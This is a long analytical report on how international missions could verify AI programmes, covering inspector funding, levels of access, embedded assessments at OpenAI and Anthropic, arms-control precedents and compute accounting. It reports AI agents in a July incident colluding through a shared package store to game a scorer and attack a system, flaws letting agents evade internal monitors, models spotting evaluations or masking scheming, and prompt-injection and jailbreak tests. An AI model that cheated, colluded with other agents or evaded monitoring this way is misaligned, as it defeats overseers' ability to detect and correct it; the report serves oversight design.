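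The inspected party can pay instead, and the Chemical Weapons Convention shows how to limit the conflict of interest this creates. A state that declares a stockpile must normally pay for verifying its destruction, but the OPCW chooses the inspectors, decides what they do and bills the state, so the state cannot hire more lenient ones. Late payment is still a risk, and unpaid bills of this kind contributed to the shortage of 2001. A mission to an AI programme could ask the host to pay for the whole term in advance, into an account that the host does not control. The host could still expel the mission, but it would not save money by doing so.

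In June 1991 the Security Council made Iraq liable for the full cost of the inspections. In the early years the money came mainly from frozen Iraqi assets and contributions from governments. When the UN began to supervise Iraq's oil exports in December 1996, it set aside 0.8 per cent of the revenue for the inspectors. UNMOVIC could therefore hire its own staff without asking any government for a donation.

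UNMOVIC's inspectors left Iraq in March 2003, shortly before the American-led invasion, and never returned, but the commission went on drawing roughly $10 million a year from Iraqi oil money until the Council closed it in 2007. Guaranteed revenue has this drawback, so an inspectorate funded that way needs a set date on which someone has to justify keeping it.

No government could seize a willing host's money in this way, but suppliers could collect a charge on chips and earmark it for inspections. A charge of $100 on each of the 35,000 chips approved for G42 would raise $3.5 million, enough to pay seven engineers $500,000 each for one year. The chips will need monitoring for more than a year, so the charge would have to recur or be much higher.

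### Who pays for AI evaluation now

Government institutes are the nearest thing to a public inspectorate for AI, but their budgets are out of proportion to the industry they would have to inspect. The US Commerce Department's testing centre has $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin's commentary in Delo. They also cite Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 59 notable models from American developers in 2025 and one from Britain. Hiring thirty engineers at $500,000 each would use up the American centre's whole annual budget, leaving nothing for computing power.

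Companies are prepared to spend much more. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that the consultancy Accenture would evaluate its models from inside the company. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. That averages at least $200 million a year from Anthropic alone, more than twice the British institute's budget, though not all of the money will be spent on inspecting Anthropic.

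Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, citing the urgency of the work, but says that funding in the long term "should come from pooled or government sources", The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports. For now, the company being examined has chosen its examiner and is paying it, a combination that the OPCW's rules avoid. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Because of that shared business, a harsh report could cost Accenture more than its evaluation fee.

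On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want AI companies to use evaluators that are not owned or governed by any frontier AI company, have no other significant business with such companies, and accept no reward "contingent on the evaluator's findings". Accenture's joint business group appears to breach the condition about other business. Some signatories, including Transluce's chief executive, run organisations that could do the same work, so they stand to gain if companies accept the conditions. The conditions are still sensible, and close to those that many countries impose on financial auditors.

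The letter rules out payment that depends on the result, but it does not forbid evaluators to take a company's money. This rule is easy to write into a contract and harder to achieve in practice. A fixed fee for 2027 is the same whatever the evaluator concludes, but the company decides in December whether to offer another for 2028. The signatories seem to have seen this problem, because they also ask for funding that evaluators can trust to continue after an unflattering report, and for protection against retaliatory lawsuits. They also want each company to admit several evaluating organisations and let them say where they disagree, which makes it harder for the company to rely on one friendly opinion.

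METR, a non-profit in California that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, relies mainly on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, including OpenAI. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. According to a post by its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, its earlier policy allowed some donations from laboratory staff if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funds. Transluce likewise takes no payment for its OpenAI pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

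An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still need its cooperation. METR makes heavy use of free model access from developers. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that METR (2026) published in June. For a later assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also unpaid, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final version. Tom's Guide learned of that arrangement because METR disclosed it. Readers can therefore make some allowance for the arrangement, although they cannot know what METR would have written without it.

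METR refuses fees, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The field is so small that an evaluator with the right skills and no such ties may be hard to find.

Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's assessors, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be "fairly compensated" rather than work for nothing, and that evaluation should be modelled on larger, established industries. The argument has some force, because donors may lose interest and an evaluator without a reliable income can't keep staff whom the laboratories would hire at once. METR's approach depends on finding enough generous donors, which probably works for a few organisations but would be an unreliable basis for inspecting dozens of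 national programmes.

Lee and Hedlin suggest that an industry association or a government agency should choose and pay the auditors of AI companies. Within one country, this would remove a company's control over its auditor. The arrangement fails when the programme belongs to the government, because the agency would then be hiring auditors to inspect its own employer.

Donors' nationality also matters more in an international mission. METR's supporters include Britain's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European Commission's AI Office. This funding causes little difficulty when METR examines a Californian company. If METR joined a mission to a British national programme, however, it would be examining a government that helps pay its salaries, and if it joined one to China, the host could object that the mission's experts depended on Western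 governments. Having an international secretariat pay the experts from a fund to which all the parties contribute would address both objections better than METR's refusal of company money does.

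## What the experts are allowed to see

An independent team with a sound mandate can still learn very little if the host shows it only a finished model. The experts' findings depend on what they may run, read, count and ask. Each further kind of access also exposes more of the host's secrets, so a mission should request only the access it needs to support its claim, and be able to explain why it needs it.

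### Matching access to claims

The least intrusive access is an API, a connection through which outsiders send questions to a model that stays on the developer's computers. It shows how the model behaves with its safeguards in place, including classifiers, which are separate filter programs that block dangerous requests. An evaluator needs a version without the safeguards to find out what the model could do for someone who got past them. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied such a "railfree" version as well as the final checkpoint. It also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering.

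These tests can still mislead. Apollo Research argues that a model capable of deception could behave well whenever it detects a test and differently once in use. Evaluators therefore need "white-box" access, which lets them examine and alter the activity inside the model. For example, they might suppress the internal signals associated with recognising a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

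Checkpoints saved during training let the experts see how a model's behaviour changed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that early in one stage of training, OpenAI's o3 model remarked in 2 per cent of cases that it might be under evaluation, and later did so in more than 20 per cent. The paper also warns that signs of scheming can grow during training and then vanish from view because the model has learned to word its reasoning innocently. An evaluator who saw only the final checkpoint could miss these signs.

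| Access | A claim it helps to test | What it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to a finished model | "The model refuses to help make nerve agents" | What it could do without safeguards |
| Safeguards switched off | "Even unrestricted, the model cannot break into a power grid" | Abilities it conceals during tests |
| Weights and checkpoints | "The model did not become more deceptive during training" | Why it changed, and whether other models exist |
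| Training code and data | "Training never rewarded the model for cheating" | Whether this code and data produced this model |
| Logs of internal use | "No agent left its test environment this year" | Events that nobody logged or that somebody erased |
| Staff interviews | "The safety team can stop a release" | What staff do not know or dare not say |
| The data centre itself | "This site holds 30,000 chips" | What the chips are computing, and other sites |

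A mission that checks a compute limit mainly needs access to the training code, the logs and the data centre, and may never need to query the model. A mission that tests the claim that a model cannot help with nerve agents needs access to the model without its safeguards, but has little reason to count chips. A host can fairly refuse an expert who asks for everything in the table to test just one of these claims.

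Developers have already given outsiders access to unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR designed the exercise to follow each company over time, whether or not it releases anything. A mission to a national programme would need the same arrangement, since a state may never release the models that matter most.

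### What governments test abroad

Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models with the developers' cooperation. In 2025 it examined whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and the then-unreleased GPT-5 for help making biological weapons. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes, internal policies and versions of the models with some protections removed, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The institute's researchers could also follow the reasoning of the models OpenAI used as monitors. They looked for ways past the safeguards and discussed their findings with the company at weekly meetings.

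The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports. In response, the company retrained models, changed its engineering and tightened policy enforcement. That is a good result for a foreign government agency without legal power over the company, but the number of vulnerabilities found is weak evidence of how many remain. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) also describes the partnership as voluntary, so the company could have ended it after the first unwelcome report.

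A foreign government can test a model without such cooperation if the developer has published the weights, as many Chinese developers do. Britain's institute can download such a model and run it on its own machines. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did this with three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and published the results in September 2025. It compared the three models with American ones on 19 sets of tests covering knowledge, programming, security and political bias.

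In one test, CAISI hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read while doing an ordinary job, such as handling email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the leading American models. In another test, it added a common trick for evading safeguards to plainly harmful requests. The DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

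CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad, so a reader might suspect that its choice of tests is biased. But when a model's weights are published, researchers in Beijing or Brussels can repeat the tests or design fairer ones. METR has also evaluated models from DeepSeek and the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels these evaluations "No company involvement".

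Published weights reveal less about how a developer trained the model. DeepSeek developed all three tested models from DeepSeek-V3, whose main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the formula 6 × *N* × *D*. Here *N* is the number of weights in use at a time (37 billion), which anyone can confirm from the published files, and *D* is the number of training tokens (14.8 trillion), for which DeepSeek is the only source. Outsiders also learn nothing about any stronger model that the company has not released, so this kind of test is much better suited to checking a claim about a product than a claim about a programme.

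### Working inside the developer

In an embedded assessment, external assessors work inside a developer with access to its internal systems, records and staff. Charnock and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, compare these assessors with the federal inspectors who must be present when American slaughterhouses operate and the two or more resident inspectors at each American nuclear power plant. The researchers list seven questions that the developer and the assessors must settle.

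Charnock and colleagues recommend that oversight cover at least three subjects: how the developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models pursue the aims the developer intended. All three depend on the developer's internal systems, which outsiders cannot easily reproduce.

They want assessors to gather information by using internal systems directly, reading documents and talking to staff, because each source can expose errors in the others. For instance, a policy may require a person to review every alarm, but the queue may contain thousands that nobody has opened, and an engineer can explain why.

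The third and fourth questions are how long an assessment lasts and what starts it. It can run for a fixed period, until the assessors have finished, or continuously. It can begin at the developer's request, on a schedule, after an incident or without warning. GovAI's team prefers a continuous presence because monitoring systems change too fast for an annual visit. Unannounced visits show ordinary work more accurately, but they are hard to arrange when the host has to vet people and prepare computers.

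The fifth question covers the terms for access, security, and the assessors' independence and legal protection. Assessors should see as much as an employee doing similar work, and a developer that refuses a request should give its reasons. The remaining questions are what the assessors may publish and who they can take a serious concern to, which could be nobody, a senior employee, the board or a government.

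Two early trials suggest that working inside a company uncovers faults that outside tests would miss. In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. Changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made the system much less likely to examine that activity. The system also missed the work of agents that other agents had started. METR thought the first flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

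METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise between 21 July and 11 August. They found a flaw that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had since repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs. A mission with a continuous presence could have done so by trying the attack again.

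### OpenAI's terms with four assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the four organisations would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and linked the work to its commitments under the White House Accord.

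Apollo has the most clearly defined task. Six of its staff will spend four months inside the company examining whether models work against their developers, which Apollo calls subversion. They will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
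4. Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The claims need different evidence. To check the first, Apollo has to see what the training rewarded. OpenAI will supply code, data, and records of training runs with their rewards and the available reasoning, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can test the second claim by questioning the models, including intermediate checkpoints. The fourth requires experiments on the monitors. The third is the hardest to establish, because a single attempt that the company didn't log would make it false, and Apollo's access covers only agreed models and periods. At best, Apollo could report that it found no attempt in the records it saw.

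METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. METR can choose its own priorities within that run and sample the checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks, and the records of what the monitors detected. The scope of a second METR assessment, of the monitors, has not yet been agreed. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight weeks of broader access in early 2027, after Transluce's six weeks on OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

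OpenAI keeps considerable control over what Apollo sees. It selects the employees who may talk to Apollo, though Apollo can suggest names. It may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would endanger security or would reveal intellectual property, but not merely because the material is unfavourable. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee outside the selected group approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish important information from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

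Critics object that the assessors have less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September, when he committed the company to "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors can read Slack, the messaging service where employees discuss their work. Zvi adds that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom the company had dismissed said that the structure made it easy to hide things. As Mother Jones notes, METR had said in October that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to the codebase and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions.

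OpenAI told the US broadcaster NPR, in a statement carried by Boise State Public Radio, that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to meet employees outside the selected group.

The critics are right that the terms fall short of the promised employee-like access, since an employee can normally talk to colleagues without approval and read the company's messages. Whether the terms are too narrow for the work depends on what is being assessed. Transluce can judge the quality of a set of tests without reading internal messages, but an assessor trying to learn whether managers overrule their safety staff would need those messages and the freedom to talk to anyone. OpenAI has so far given access for checking technical claims about its models, and much less for checking claims about its own conduct.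 A government would be tempted to limit foreign experts in the same way.

### Six days investigating the July incident

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows what a team can do when the host cooperates but controls the evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which they had to exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they discovered they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. Some had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and more than half of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

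METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR researchers and one from Redwood reconstructed these events. On 29 July they agreed on seven questions with OpenAI: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test encouraged them to misbehave. OpenAI had asked for the last one. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and whether OpenAI's own inquiry was sound. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months.

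The researchers had planned two days on site. They began with about 285 transcripts, records of what individual agents did and thought, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their draft reports, they pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a much simpler search for agents that had used the message board. They already had some of these. METR says the broader data greatly strengthened the report. If OpenAI had been less willing, the investigators would have had to rely on a sample picked by the company they were investigating.

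They could test how complete the final data was by taking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts contained slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves or question the main model involved, which the company said it had deactivated and encrypted.

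There was too much evidence for three people to read. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. If the average was two million, 1,300 transcripts would contain 2.6 billion, and someone reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need 130,000 hours, or about 65 working years. The team therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. By the last visit, OpenAI allowed them to process 400 million tokens a minute, enough to go through 2.6 billion in less than seven minutes.

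The analysis agents made errors that the researchers sometimes took a long time to notice, and produced more than a thousand pages that were hard to check. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that the model had lied. The basic account is better supported, because the researchers could trace messages to the agents that wrote them and read important passages themselves. The researchers' impressions of what those agents intended deserve more caution.

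### Managed access

The more a mission sees, the more a spy or thief could take from it. An assessor who studies the barriers around a dangerous model also learns how to get through them, and anyone who stole the model's weights would gain the capabilities that the mission exists to control. But if the host refuses access whenever such a concern arises, it can use the need to protect genuine secrets to hide that it has broken a promise. Arms inspectors have dealt with this problem through managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the claim being checked.

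The managed access rules for challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) let a host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. The host can limit the analysis of samples to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists and their breakdown products. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings to inspect, instead of opening every one. But a host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern in another way.

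Random choice works well when cheating is widespread. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 racks of servers and the host has misdescribed 50. Inspectors who pick 60 racks at random and open them have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 50, and the other 940 stay closed. If the host has misdescribed only one rack, the chance is 6 per cent.

The CWC's timetable would suit AI less well. A host can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before letting them into the site. Some chemical residues last much longer than that, but training logs are much easier to destroy. The procedure has also never been tested against a host with something to hide.

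American inspectors gained much more practical experience at Votkinsk. The Soviet factory there assembled the SS-25, a long-range missile that the INF Treaty allowed but that had a stage similar in appearance to one in the banned SS-20. The Americans had to make sure that no SS-20s left the factory, and the treaty gave them a way to do this without entering the assembly halls.

The treaty's inspection protocol required every vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20 or its longest stage to leave the factory through one gate. That gate could have no more than one road and one railway line, at most 50 metres apart. The factory could have only two other exits, both with sensors. The inspectors could watch the gate, patrol the perimeter and measure what came out. Eight times a year, they could also have a missile's canister opened and look inside. This allowed the United States to check whether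 SS-20s were leaving the factory while the Soviet Union kept its production methods secret.

The protocol also permitted equipment that could image a canister's contents, and the Americans installed a large X-ray machine. Though carefully written, the protocol left room for the two sides to disagree about how to use the machine. In March 1990, while they were still arguing, Soviet officials sent missiles out of the plant without letting the inspectors scan them. An AI mission should settle the working procedure for each instrument before arriving.

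A mission could monitor the gate of a data centre in much the same way, recording every chip that enters or leaves. But unlike a missile, which has to leave by road or rail, a finished model can be sent out over a cable, and a training run need not send anything out at all. Inspectors at the gate could therefore confirm how much computing equipment a site has, but not what the host does with it.

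Nuclear warheads pose a harder version of the problem, because the measurement itself is secret. An inspector who saw a detailed reading of a warhead's radiation could confirm that the object was genuine, but would also learn a good deal about its design. In August 2000 American scientists at Los Alamos showed a Russian delegation a solution. They placed a computer, called an information barrier, between the detector and the viewers. It compared the readings with agreed thresholds and lit a green or red lamp for each of six properties, including whether the object contained plutonium and whether the mass exceeded a set amount.

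The host must be sure that such a box reveals nothing more, and the inspectors that its green lamp does not light for every object. If the host builds several identical boxes, the inspectors can choose one to use and another to take apart. They should not dismantle the one that has measured a warhead, because it might retain secrets. This solution to the problem of mutual trust is plausible but unproven, since no treaty has yet relied on a device of this kind to confirm warheads.

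### Reading rooms, restricted queries and stolen weights

A reading room is the simplest way to apply managed access to AI. In American patent cases, experts for one company read the other's source code on a secured computer, where every visit is logged and they cannot take copies away. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in a lockable room at the bank they are examining and can read its systems but not alter them. In a similar room, AI inspectors could read training code and policies, write notes, and leave the notes there until both sides had checked them for secrets. The host should be able to remove passwords and trade secrets from the notes, but not the inspectors' conclusions.

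Restricted queries resemble the warhead detector. Both sides approve a program, which the mission runs on the training records without reading them. The program adds up the operations in each run and reports only whether any total exceeded 10²⁶, so the host keeps its methods and exact figures secret. The result is only as reliable as the records, and testing those is a separate problem, which a mission might approach, for example, by re-running part of a workload.

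Yes-or-no answers can also reveal more than they seem to. If inspectors may choose the threshold each time, they can ask whether a run exceeded half the limit, then a quarter or three-quarters, depending on the answer. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers locate the figure to within a thousandth of the original range. The two sides should fix the thresholds before the visit and limit how often the mission can ask.

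A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, occupies two terabytes and would fit on a drive in an inspector's pocket. To protect the weights from theft, the host should supply the computers and keep them on site, as OpenAI did for METR and Redwood, whose researchers also had an escort. The host can also limit how much data leaves the room electronically. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, copying the model would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years.

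Charnock and colleagues argue that for sensitive systems, working on site is safer than a remote connection, because remote access puts passwords and other credentials on the internet, where a third party can steal them through the evaluator's own network. A guarded room on site removes that risk but puts the inspectors closer to everything else in the building.

The host could still lose valuable information in two ways. An inspector with unlimited queries could collect a model's answers and use them to train a cheaper imitation, so the host has reason to cap the number of queries and keep the answers on site. An inspector could also memorise a better training method, which might fit into three sentences, and no search at the door would detect it. The host cannot make inspectors forget what they learn, but it can keep them away from unrelated research and ask them not to work for a rival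 for a year or two.

### From company pilots to state programmes

Some lessons from the company pilots apply directly to a national programme. The physical precautions would work as well in a ministry's laboratory as in San Francisco. The faults at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that a mission should use the host's real systems rather than a demonstration copy. The July investigation suggests that it should ask for all the records in a category, not just those the host thinks relevant. It also suggests that the mission should have the right to return if the first batch leaves gaps. OpenAI allowed return visits as a favour, but a mandate could require the host to allow them.

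Other features of the pilots depend on the host's motives. Companies invited METR partly to find faults they wanted to repair, and a developer benefits from learning that an agent can evade its monitors, whereas a government that has secretly broken a compute limit gains nothing if an expert discovers the breach. The pilots therefore show that skilled outsiders can find honest mistakes in a few weeks, but they are weak evidence that the same people would find something the host had spent a year concealing.

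The pilots also took place under laws that gave both sides some protection. If an assessor in California breaks a confidentiality agreement, the company can sue. A host state would have little chance of enforcing such an agreement against an expert who had returned to a rival country, so it will want tighter limits on what experts see. GovAI's last resort for an unresolved concern is a report to a government body. That is of little use when the government runs the programme, so the mandate would have to name another recipient.

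Staff interviews would probably suffer most. OpenAI's dismissed researchers could denounce the access terms in public, and readers could weigh their complaints against the company's reply. Scientists in a military laboratory might go to prison for doing the same. Private interviews help only if the host cannot work out who said what, which is hard to ensure when only six people know the answer. A mission to a secretive state should expect to rely more on machines and records, and less on staff speaking frankly, than the assessors at OpenAI do.

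The mission would also need its own AI for the analysis. METR's team used OpenAI's model on OpenAI's computers, which was tolerable because the host wanted to understand what had happened. A dishonest host could supply a model trained to overlook the evidence, and three experts with billions of tokens to read might never notice. But if the mission brought a model on its own sealed computer, the host would have to let in a machine that might be copying its secrets. The information barrier for warheads raises the same difficulty, and the same remedy might help. The mission could prepare several identical computers, let the host take one apart, and leave the one used on the host's records behind in the building.

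## How access becomes a verified finding

Access lets a mission see what a host has, but to verify a claim, the mission also needs evidence that the host could not have manipulated. In 1986, a group of private American scientists began collecting such evidence inside the Soviet Union with their own instruments.

### American seismometers near a Soviet test site

American governments had sought a complete ban on nuclear tests since the 1950s, but they doubted they could catch the Soviet Union breaking one. A seismometer thousands of kilometres away can miss the ground waves from a small underground explosion. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, therefore proposed putting seismometers near the main test sites of both countries.

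Thomas Cochran, a scientist at NRDC, negotiated the project with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987), he recounts that the Academy got its government's approval within a week and that NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. The first station opened on 9 July 1986. By the end of August there were three, about 200 kilometres from the test site in eastern Kazakhstan.

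The Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California lent most of the first instruments, and pairs of American seismologists took turns running them with Soviet colleagues. The teams later installed more sensitive seismometers in boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, where there is less noise. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), these would detect explosions at the test site as small as a few tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb was equivalent to about 15,000 tons.

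When the Soviet Union resumed its tests in February 1987, after suspending them in 1985, it ordered the Americans to switch off their equipment. *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that Cochran had asked the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to let the instruments run, but without success. Before each test a military official flew to each station, where the staff shut down and sealed the instruments. The staff could restart them only after an official returned. In the first two months the stations were off about half the time, partly because the staff had trouble getting back to them.

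Cochran argued that the shutdowns did little harm, because they gave NRDC advance notice of official tests and the project was meant to show that scientists could detect secret ones. His argument is fair for the periods when the instruments were running, but Soviet officials could have exploded a second, smaller device during any shutdown, and these stations would have missed it.

### Conditions for verification

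A claim is verifiable only if evidence could disprove it. "No nuclear explosion took place at this site in August" is verifiable because it specifies an event, a place and a period, so a single explosion recorded there that month would disprove it. "The Soviet Union wants peace" specifies none of these, and a seismometer could not test it.

The evidence also has to be independent of the host. NRDC's scientists knew where their seismometers came from and could check that they worked. In September 1987 the American and Soviet teams set off three large chemical explosions to measure how sensitive the stations were. Without such a test, a quiet recording could mean that nothing had exploded or that the instrument was broken.

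Finally, the mission has to choose for itself what to examine. The Soviet shutdowns took this choice away for days at a time. If an AI host could decide which weeks of records the mission saw, it could hide a forbidden training run by scheduling it in the other weeks.

The United States also made access difficult. It would not let Soviet seismologists visit the planned stations in Nevada and California unless they first watched an American nuclear explosion and a demonstration of Washington's preferred measuring technique. They declined, so they had to help choose the sites from slides, rock samples and maps.

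### From a declaration to a comparison

An AI mission has to meet the same conditions in data centres whose owner considers almost everything on the chips secret. The method researchers have worked out starts with the host declaring its chips and the workloads they ran. The host keeps the code, data and checkpoints for each training run and gives the mission only a hash of each file, a short string calculated from the file's contents. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its hash. The host thus commits to one version of its records before it knows which of them the mission will check.

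Inspectors then count the chips, seal the racks and install cameras to show whether anyone adds or removes equipment. They may also need to test some chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, points out that a manufacturer could help the host by understating how fast its chips are. Inspectors could compare a few of them with chips whose speed they already know.

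The next step is to record what the chips do. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It would hash all the traffic and send the mission only the hashes. An optical splitter would give the host a copy of the same signal, so the host could confirm that nothing else was being sent. The device would also even out the timing of data packets and rewrite some of their headers, because a host could hide messages in either.

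Nobody has built this device yet, but its designers think a demonstration version would cost about as much as a few months' work by a small engineering team. The device would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out of the data centre by cable unnoticed. It would not stop the training itself, and guards would still have to stop people from carrying the model out on a drive.

Taps on the cables between servers would reveal more about the work. But each cable could carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a mission could store only random samples. Baker and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows how to prove from such traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program.

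A simpler instrument measures electric current. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. He built a detector from recordings of the declared work, which was answering queries and standing idle, and had it flag anything different. He gave it no examples of model training, but it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary queries, typically within three seconds.

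The method's serious weakness is that the host can tamper with the recordings that define normal work. When Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed one kind of hidden training completely. It also raised no alarm on declared work, so there was no sign of a fault. In another faulty set-up, it missed all 188 episodes, again with no sign of a fault. Inspectors could expose the second fault by running some training themselves and checking whether the detector flagged it, much as the seismologists set off explosions. The same test would not expose the tampering, because the detector still flagged training done openly. Kimpson used a small model on a single chip and did not test an operator who adapts to the detector.

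The mission can now choose records at random and have the host produce the files behind them. If a file does not match its hash, somebody has altered it. If it matches, the mission still has to find out whether the host did the work described, which it can do by repeating part of that work. It might load the 41st checkpoint of a training run, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether the result matches the 42nd.

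Suppose a run of 10²⁶ operations has 1,000 equal intervals between checkpoints. Repeating ten intervals takes 10²⁴ operations, which would occupy 1,000 chips for about 29 days if each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The mission therefore needs a fairly large computer of its own.

Both sides have to trust this computer. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues suggest, the mission supplies and operates the chips, while the host guards the room around them, searches people as they leave and limits what data goes out. The host's files can enter freely, but the only output might be "pass" or "fail" for each record. This extends managed access from documents and rooms to the calculation.

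Even an honest host's work may not repeat exactly, because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. *LLM-42* (2026) attributes varying answers from language models partly to this effect, and proposes making them repeatable by recomputing the text in a fixed order before the user sees it.

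The alternative is to accept small differences. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that recomputes small regions of a training run in a protected part of a processor and allows for rounding. *DiFR* (2025) replays a model's answers with the same random choices the provider used, and reports that this reveals even subtle departures from the declared settings. It did not test speculative decoding, a common shortcut in which a quick method drafts text for the main model to check.

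A host could also try to forge a training run that would still pass when repeated. It might submit "training" code that copies finished weights out of a data file, or join pieces of different runs together. Baker and colleagues recommend several countermeasures, such as requiring the host to use its data in a verifiably random order and checking that each checkpoint has memorised recent data especially well. Researchers have done only limited testing of these defences, and a new kind of forgery might get past them.

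### Balancing the compute account

Re-running tests only the workloads that the host declared. To find out whether the declared chips did anything else, the mission has to account for their total capacity, as in the earlier example of 50,000 chips. Suppose there are 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the mission estimates that the host used 40 per cent of that speed over 90 days:

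10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

If the declared workloads add up to 2.5 × 10²⁵, about a fifth of the estimated total is missing. That is as much as the whole cluster could do in nearly 18 days.

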